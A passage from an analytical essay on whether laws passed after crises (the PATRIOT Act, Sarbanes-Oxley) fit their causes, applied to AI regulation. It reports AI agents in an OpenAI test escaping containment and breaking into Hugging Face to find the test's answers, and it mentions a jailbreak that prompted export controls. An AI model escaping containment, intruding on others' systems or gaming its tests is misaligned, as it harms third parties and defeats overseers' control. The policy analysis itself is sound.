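The 2006 law tightened section 215. Investigators had originally only had to state that the records were for an authorized investigation, but the law required them to give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to it. A senior FBI official had to approve requests for library, medical, tax and similar records, and a business that received an order could challenge it in court. For roving wiretaps, investigators had to notify the court, normally within ten days, when they began listening at a new place. Congress also regulated delayed-notice searches, a power that was not expiring, and required the yearly count of them, as the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report* page explains. Critics might never have had those figures, their best numbers, without the deadline for renewing the expiring powers.

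But the new word "relevant" restrained the government very little. Liu writes that in the same year, the government began using section 215 orders to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when, and for how long. The court accepted that the records as a whole were relevant because investigators might need to search them for terrorists' contacts. The public didn't know about this during the renewals of 2010 and 2011, and some members of Congress later said that they hadn't known either. Feingold's 2009 bill to tighten both sections never received a vote. Legislators who must vote on a power by a deadline still can't review uses of it that they don't know about.

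Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the programme's existence in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorized the programme. The provisions were due to expire within weeks, so supporters of surveillance could not wait for the scandal to pass. The provisions lapsed for a day, and then Congress renewed them in the USA FREEDOM Act with a ban on bulk collection.

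Under the new law each request had to name something specific, such as a person, an account or a phone. Naming only a state or a phone company was no longer enough. In terrorism cases the government could also collect the call records of people who had been in contact with the target, so if Alice called Bob and Bob called Charles, one order on Alice's number could produce records of both calls. This narrower system worked badly. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of call records because phone companies had sent it data it had no authority to receive.

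The Snowden leak was itself a focusing event, and it led Congress to reduce the government's powers. The ratchet argument usually leaves out shocks that have this effect.

All three provisions expired in March 2020. The House had voted four days earlier to renew them while abolishing the call-records system, and the Senate passed its own version in May, but the two chambers never agreed on a final text. GBH's *With old GOP consensus changed, Senate set to resume debate on FISA* (2020) attributed the lapse partly to Congress's work on coronavirus relief. According to The New York Times, majorities in both chambers wanted renewal but disagreed about new limits on the FBI after an inspector general found serious errors in its surveillance applications. In April 2024, the Congressional Research Service still listed the provisions as expired.

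This is almost the opposite of what the third premise predicts. Disagreement between the chambers and lack of time normally protect a law from repeal, but here they prevented renewal, even though most legislators wanted the powers to continue. Fear of blame also had less effect because nobody had to vote to weaken the country's defences.

After the powers expired, an exception kept them available for investigations that had begun, or offences that had occurred, before the deadline. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) told two senators in October 2020 that the FBI had not used the expired powers in newer investigations but had still obtained some orders in older ones. It also complained of "critical gaps". For new cases, the law on business records went back to its text of 25 October 2001, the day before Bush signed the act, which covered only four kinds of business.

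### The case against panic and ratchets

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject two of the critics' claims, which they call the panic thesis (that frightened governments make bad policy) and the ratchet thesis (that emergency powers outlast the emergency). They argue that fear can also sharpen attention and overcome complacency. A government that has just been attacked may judge the danger better than one that has had years of peace.

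They ask what mechanism would create a ratchet, letting powers grow but stopping them from shrinking. Inertia doesn't explain it, they argue, because inertia should protect peacetime liberties as well as wartime powers. They also argue that if every emergency left the government permanently stronger at the expense of liberty, Americans should have fewer civil liberties now than in the nineteenth century, but they have more. Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which punished criticism of the government in wartime, within three years.

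The critics can explain why crisis laws might persist. Politicians fear blame, and one who restores a liberty before an attack is in much more political danger than one who fails to restore it. Some crisis powers have also lasted. Within a week of the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized military force against those responsible and set no end date. Presidents were still relying on that authorization more than twenty years later, against groups that did not exist in 2001. But a general ratchet, in which crises permanently reduce civil liberties, is hard to believe in, because the long-run decline would be visible by now.

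Posner and Vermeule's position also suggests that Congress may have made the fourteen provisions permanent because legislators thought they were useful, in which case their survival is poor evidence of a ratchet. The provisions would have expired if Congress had done nothing. Congress kept them four years after the attacks and after long hearings, which is roughly the calm second look that Romano wants. One of them had helped to remove the "wall" that limited cooperation between intelligence officers and criminal investigators, a problem that inquiries into the attacks had identified. But fear of blame may also have influenced the votes, and the two motives can't be told apart from the voting record.

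### Loosening SOX without an expiry date

SOX had no general sunset clause, so its opponents needed Congress or a regulator to act. They got some relief. The most expensive requirement was the outside audit of internal controls under section 404. The SEC repeatedly postponed it for the smallest listed companies, and in 2007 the audit regulator replaced its original standard with a less burdensome one. Congress then made two exemptions:

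- The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 permanently exempted companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million.
- The JOBS Act of 2012 exempted most newly listed companies with annual revenue below $1 billion for up to five years.

The first exemption fits poorly with the iron law, because Congress loosened one crisis law while passing another. In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to many companies with revenue below $100 million. Exempt companies' managers still have to assess internal controls.

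These changes left the core of the four governance rules that Romano attacked intact. Audit committees must still be fully independent, and the ban on loans to executives remains. Congress and the SEC relaxed requirements that small companies could show were expensive, but not the rules with the weakest evidence behind them, which cost each company less and gave nobody much reason to campaign against them. SOX has therefore been easier to adjust than the third premise suggests, though not where Romano most wanted change.

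In 2025, Congress nearly abolished the audit regulator that SOX created. The House passed a budget bill in May that would have moved the regulator's work to the SEC. Budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but only if their provisions are mainly about the budget. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that this provision did not qualify. Keeping it would have taken 60 of 100 votes, so Republicans dropped it. The institutional stickiness Romano describes thus saved the part of SOX that the law's defenders value most. It gives less protection against slower change, because the SEC appoints the regulator's board and approves its budget. The board's chair left in July 2025, after new leadership had taken over at the SEC.

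### Ways to force a second look

Romano's 2005 article offers three versions of a proposal that emergency laws carry a date for review. She does not expect Congress to wait for calmer times to legislate.

Under the first of Romano's three options, Congress reviews the law itself, and the law expires unless Congress renews it. This approach became popular in the 1970s, and Congress used it for the agency that regulates commodity futures. Romano concedes that fixed dates are inflexible and that the reviews would add to Congress's workload. Under the second, the agency that enforces the law reviews it after three or four years, collects the relevant research and reports to Congress. The law ends unless the agency recommends renewal and Congress renews it. Romano also concedes that an agency will seldom recommend giving up its own powers. The third option uses an outside panel of academics, investors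 and people from industry, appointed by the president and party leaders in Congress. The panel could run the whole review or advise the agency.

Romano returned to the idea with the ecologist Simon Levin in *Sunsetting as an Adaptive Strategy* (2021), which compares law with living systems that have to adapt as their surroundings change. This argument for sunsets applies even to rules written carefully and without panic, because they can also become outdated, and are likely to do so sooner in an industry that changes quickly.

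In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed strict time limits on emergency powers used after a terrorist attack, such as detention without the usual evidence. The president could act alone for only a week or two. Congress could then extend the powers for two months by a simple majority, for another two by 60%, for two more by 70%, and after that only by 80%. Extensions would get harder to pass as the shock faded, so a small minority could eventually end the emergency.

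The PATRIOT Act votes give a rough idea of how much difference this would make. About 84% of the House members who voted in October 2001 supported the act, above Ackerman's highest threshold of 80%. The House approved the main renewal bill in December 2005 by 251 votes to 174, or 59%, and the 2011 renewal by 250 to 153, or 62%. Both renewals would have failed at 80%, though members might have voted differently under such a rule. The scheme would be weaker as an ordinary statute, because a later majority could change it.

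One objection to all these designs is that renewal becomes routine. Seven of the nine extensions in the table changed nothing, and Congress attached some of them to spending bills. Section 702 of FISA, a separate power from 2008 to collect foreigners' communications, has followed a similar course. In April 2026 Congress extended it by six weeks, with a House vote of 261 to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). This was the second short extension in ten days, and CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called it "a regular ritual for the Hill". But by 12 June attempts to extend the power again had failed, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) explained that collection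 could still continue until the court's yearly approval ran out. Routine renewal can therefore break down, but a deadline puts less pressure on Congress than it seems to when collection can continue after it.

Coffee's objection is more serious for regulation. He argues that a sunset clause helps industry, because by the deadline the public has lost interest but lobbyists are still active. Superfund, the 1980 law on toxic waste, is a good example. The law stayed in force, but its special taxes on oil and chemical companies, the part that industry most wanted to lose, expired at the end of 1995. Congress did not begin to restore them until 2021, and in the meantime ordinary taxpayers paid for much more of the clean-up.

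Whether a sunset clause corrects mistakes or destroys useful rules thus depends heavily on who is organized when the law is due to expire. Expiry worked against the better-organized side in the case of the PATRIOT Act, because intelligence agencies wanted its powers renewed, but it usually favours that side when the rules are financial. McDonnell finds that American financial regulation has tended to become too strict after crises and too loose in booms, but has been about right on average. If so, a sunset date that falls in a boom would remove rules when regulation is already too loose.

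A compulsory review without automatic expiry avoids that risk, but Congress can ignore the review's findings. Dodd-Frank ordered the SEC to study whether somewhat larger companies, with publicly held shares worth between $75 million and $250 million, should also be exempt from the outside audit of their controls. In 2011 the agency's staff recommended keeping the requirement for them, much as Romano would have predicted. A year later Congress passed the JOBS Act, which exempted newly listed companies of that size and many larger ones.

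## What the warning implies for AI rules written after an incident

A post-incident AI rule is a law or executive order on AI that a government adopts in response to a particular harmful or alarming event. The main warnings against hasty AI laws are about legislating early on any new technology, which is slightly different from legislating in response to an event.

The law scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky", which is close to Romano's third premise. They compare writing durable rules for particular AI technologies to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". One state's mistake can also spread. California's furniture flammability standard became in effect a national one, and manufacturers across the country added flame retardants that may be toxic. Frazier, in *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, borrows the term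 "zombie laws" for rules that outlive the reasons for them. One such rule requires truck drivers to put warning triangles around a parked truck, but a driverless truck has no driver to place them.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT. Dickinson would rather leave most AI harms to the general law on negligence, defective products and fraud, which courts can adapt case by case.

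Dickinson and Frazier's advice about timing differs from Romano's because they want legislators to learn from experience, which includes incidents. Anyone who took both warnings literally would not legislate before a disaster, because nobody understands the danger yet, or soon after one, because nobody understands the cause yet. They would have to wait some years for a quiet period, and by then, if Coffee is right, the industry will have regained control.

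Writers on AI seldom mention the crisis-law debate by name. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) does, but it treats the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a model to copy. It argues that AI developers report on their own safety tests without outside checks or personal liability, much as companies reported their profits before Enron. Romano's evidence gives little reason to oppose outside checks, because she left the new audit regulator out of her analysis. Her evidence is more relevant to personal liability, which resembles the certification rule whose effect on fraud is still unclear. The rest of the case for applying her warning to AI is mostly inferred from finance and surveillance.

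### Rules that followed a success

AI rules have multiplied without a disaster. In a hand-compiled list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, AI rules rose from 1.8 a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 12 a year afterwards. Press coverage of AI was unusually favourable at the time. Laws, public interest and the technology all grew together, so the figures can't show what caused the rise. But they suggest that an impressive product can create an opportunity for new rules, just as a frightening event can.

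Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that AI safety campaigners used this window badly. They asked for rules against dangers that mostly had not appeared yet, so the burdens were immediate while the benefits were distant. Some officials came to see AI-assisted pathogens as a more urgent threat than the evidence justified, and the campaigners lost credibility when further evidence arrived. California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, failed in 2024, and the opposition to it remained organized. Leicht would have concentrated on government AI safety institutes, which met less resistance and would have had trusted experts ready for the next window.

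### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

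The stated trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also reveal.

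Outsiders had little way to judge who was right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

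The order was an administrative letter, not a law, but it is a useful test of the argument. The first premise fits well, because the government acted while the basic facts were in dispute. The second fits in a modified form, because officials used a ready-made power, which they had previously applied to things like advanced chips, instead of a ready-made bill. The third fits badly, because an order that one department can issue in an afternoon is also easy to withdraw. It lacks the obstacles that protect a statute from repeal. President Biden's 2023 order on AI ended just as abruptly when Trump revoked it on his first day in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

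Some things outlasted the episode. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models for testing before release, and that it also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

The Trump administration was already developing a broader system of government testing. Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models. The order said it did not authorize mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly completed the details in early August but kept them private, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. They were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed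 what outsiders did not know, including which models the system covers.

The export controls gave companies a strong reason to treat voluntary testing as compulsory, though they did not create this framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument within two weeks and also cited OpenAI, which had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An informal practice like this can grow without any law for Congress to amend or let expire. A future president could end it immediately, but until then it gets less scrutiny than the PATRIOT Act did.

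### A bill older than its incident

A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) described "tens of thousands of automated actions". Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

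Two days after that, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example of the danger. Their bill would require large AI companies to be able to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a response in an emergency. But the draft was dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies had heard of the breach, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

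The bill also fitted the breach poorly. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Since OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, the same event probably wouldn't trigger the new emergency power. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* gives the same reading of the draft.

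This is the closest AI has come to the mismatch Romano describes, though the sponsors also cited a better example, the June export controls. Lieu argued that Washington had improvised with a trade law because it had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The bill addresses that problem directly. The testing exclusion is a smaller defect that a committee could remove with one amendment if it noticed in time.

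Klonick (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*. She thinks a kill switch fits OpenAI's story about models too powerful to contain, but not what happened. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test and set up the containment badly. Most existing and proposed rules also don't cover models that a company uses internally. She would require incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards and liability for harm to others. She also expects whatever Congress picks to be hard to replace, as cookie notices on websites have been.

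*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also focuses on the flow of information. A narrow reporting rule could close the legal gap its title describes.

Klonick was confident about the cause only eight days after OpenAI's admission, when, according to KQED, the companies were still preparing a fuller report. Her account also plays down the abilities of the agents, which found and used a previously unknown software flaw. But her proposals depend less on the diagnosis, because incident reports and audits would help investigators whether the main cause was a careless company or an unusually capable model.

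The breach did not produce a quick law. Within days, six House members proposed independent security audits (*White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*), which was a closer fit. But *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that senators at a hearing on 30 September were still divided over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. It also reported that a campaign group had sued OpenAI the day before under California's computer-access law, asking the court to bar its agents from other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit meritless. The case will test Dickinson's view that existing law can handle AI incidents, including an intrusion that no human ordered.

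### Whether to write the rules in advance

Some campaigners want to prepare much more before the next crisis. *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urges every AI policy organization to write detailed plans for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and to update them twice a year. The post argues that officials have no time to think in a crisis, so they use ideas they already know. After the September 11 attacks, for example, the US government put old reports on intelligence reform into law, which the post tentatively considers good, and went to war with Iraq, which it considers bad.

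That example supports Romano as much as it supports the checklist. Both responses came from ideas people already held, so preparation alone did not make them suitable. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* similarly observes that policies adopted in a crisis are often those that are ready and look easy.

Campaigners also disagree about which policies would backfire. Some fear a rule that limits the release of AI models but not their training, because outsiders wouldn't see what the models can do until much more powerful ones appeared. Others reply that such a rule would slow the whole field by reducing revenue and investment. Commenters on the checklist post expected a wave of AI-assisted hacking to bring demands for a ban on openly available models. One worried that people would then treat AI purely as a security problem and pay less attention to systems that pursue the wrong goals. Campaigners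 who draft a bill today have to take a side in these disputes with little evidence.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, proposes reducing the risk by having governments agree in advance on the scope, main duties and enforcement of an "off-the-shelf" agreement. The agreement would have separate modules, so governments could pick the parts that suit the crisis, and they could amend it later. Emergency powers would start only under conditions defined beforehand, and courts could review their use.

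The institute's main precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an international agreement to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. A full draft existed years before governments were ready to sign, which shows that an old draft can save time. But no sudden crisis led to the agreement, and the negotiators already knew which gases they wanted to restrict. The amendment is therefore weak evidence that a draft written in advance would suit an AI accident nobody had foreseen.

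Advance drafting can reduce the mismatch or cause it, depending on how the draft treats the remedy. If Romano is right that Congress won't wait for calmer times, the alternative to a prepared draft is often a rushed one, like the loan ban in SOX. The drug law of 1938 did better because its drafters added a new section to an old bill once they knew the cause. On this evidence, a prepared draft is most useful when it leaves the choice of remedy open until investigators report. Sponsors who present the same remedy whatever the cause do harm.

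Even with modules, an organization that has spent years on a licensing bill will be tempted to see every incident as a reason for licensing. One safeguard would be to write down in advance which findings would make each module unsuitable.

In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the idea that governments get only one chance to regulate AI. They note that the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's AI Act before it had fully come into force. They also recall that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected exploding boilers. Regulators can correct such errors if they keep learning. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede that rules are more likely to persist than to be reconsidered. Commentators also attributed the European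 revision partly to American pressure, which suggests that rules can change quickly for reasons unrelated to evidence.

### A hospital attack and a licensing bill

Suppose that AI agents disrupt a network of hospitals. Surgeons cancel operations and ambulances have to go elsewhere. Within a week, a member of Congress offers a bill drafted two years earlier, under which nobody may release a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power without a federal licence. Whether it addresses the cause depends on facts that nobody has yet:

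| What investigators eventually find | Would the licence have helped? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The hospitals had not fixed a known software flaw | Perhaps slightly | Money and deadlines for hospital security |
| The agents escaped from a developer's internal test | No, because the model was unreleased | Audits of testing and containment |
| Criminals altered a small, freely downloadable model | No, because it was below the threshold | Better hospital defences and policing |
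| A developer released a large model that had failed safety tests | Probably | The licence itself |

The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack is a precedent for the first row. It encrypted files at more than a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Chatham House calls it an avoidable crisis with a fairly simple fix, because the attackers used a known flaw. Requiring a licence for powerful software would not have addressed that flaw.

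Little evidence supports a compute threshold. Computing power is a rough guide to a model's ability, because developers use more of it to build more capable models, and regulators can measure it before a model exists. But Dickinson and Frazier argue that it may be a poor guide to harm, and that a fixed threshold soon covers many more models than legislators intended.

The same problem determines what the bill would cost small firms. Suppose the bill sets a fixed computing threshold that covers models costing $100 million to train today, and the price of computing halves every two years. After six years, the same amount of computing would cost $12.5 million, which many smaller companies could afford. A $2 million licence application would add 2% to the training cost today, but 16% after six years. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing can protect established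 companies from competition, much as Blankfein said of bank regulation.

The Kill Switch Act avoids much of this. According to Klonick, it covers only companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, and only for models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. But a dollar threshold for training has the opposite weakness, because increasingly capable models can stay below it as computing gets cheaper.

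Dickinson and Frazier would add a sunset clause, a mandatory study of the law's effects, and a "sunrise" clause that delays enforcement until the agency has the staff and tests it needs. A sunrise clause would keep officials from approving models they can't assess, but it would also delay protection just after an attack. A sunset clause has the weakness that Superfund's taxes revealed, since AI companies will still have lobbyists when the public has lost interest.

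The effect of an expiry date depends on which law expires. ArcaMax reported on a bipartisan federal AI bill, backed by Representative Lori Trahan, that would override state laws on the development of AI models, with a three-year sunset. This sunset would protect regulation, because the states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing.

In the hospital case, a better first law would pay for urgent repairs, set a date for the investigators' report and order everyone involved to preserve their records. Congress could keep the licensing bill ready and vote on it after the report. Interest might fade before then, so the first law could also guarantee the bill a vote.

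### Where AI differs from finance

AI changes faster than banking, which strengthens the case for review dates but weakens the case for waiting, because a long inquiry may describe models that nobody uses any more. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which is about China, examines a way to address this problem. Developers test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, and the results determine which safety measures apply from a set planned in advance. The rules then depend on what a model can do rather than on the details of the last accident, but the approach works only if the tests detect those abilities.

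Evidence about which AI rules work is even scarcer than it was for SOX. Romano could collect dozens of studies of audit committees and consulting fees, whereas the main indexes of AI policy mostly count laws and programmes without measuring their effects. Frazier suggests building experiments into legislation, with some developers following one set of safety procedures and others following another. But very few companies build the most advanced models. If six took part, three under each set, there would be twenty ways to divide them. Even if the three under the first set had the three best safety records, that result would occur by chance one time in twenty. Experiments could still work for frequent outcomes, such as the flaws each testing method finds, but not for rare disasters.

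Some AI harms might be irreversible, so delay is risky too. Suppose a hasty law costs $1 billion a year more than a careful one and Congress takes ten years to correct it, for a total of $10 billion. Suppose also that waiting for the careful law leaves a 1% chance of a disaster that the hasty one would have prevented. Waiting is then the worse choice if the disaster would do more than $1 trillion of damage. A sunset clause that limited the mistake to three years would lower that threshold to $300 billion.

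People who expect AI to cause catastrophes will find those sums small, while others will doubt the 1%. The calculation also assumes that the hasty law would have prevented the disaster. If the law targets the wrong cause, waiting makes no one less safe, however terrible the disaster. The possibility of catastrophe is therefore a reason to act quickly only on measures likely to help prevent it. Some of the people most worried about AI doubt that governments would choose such measures. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* calls it a fantasy that a large shock would suddenly make the world respond sensibly, and cites the response to COVID-19 as a reason for doubt.
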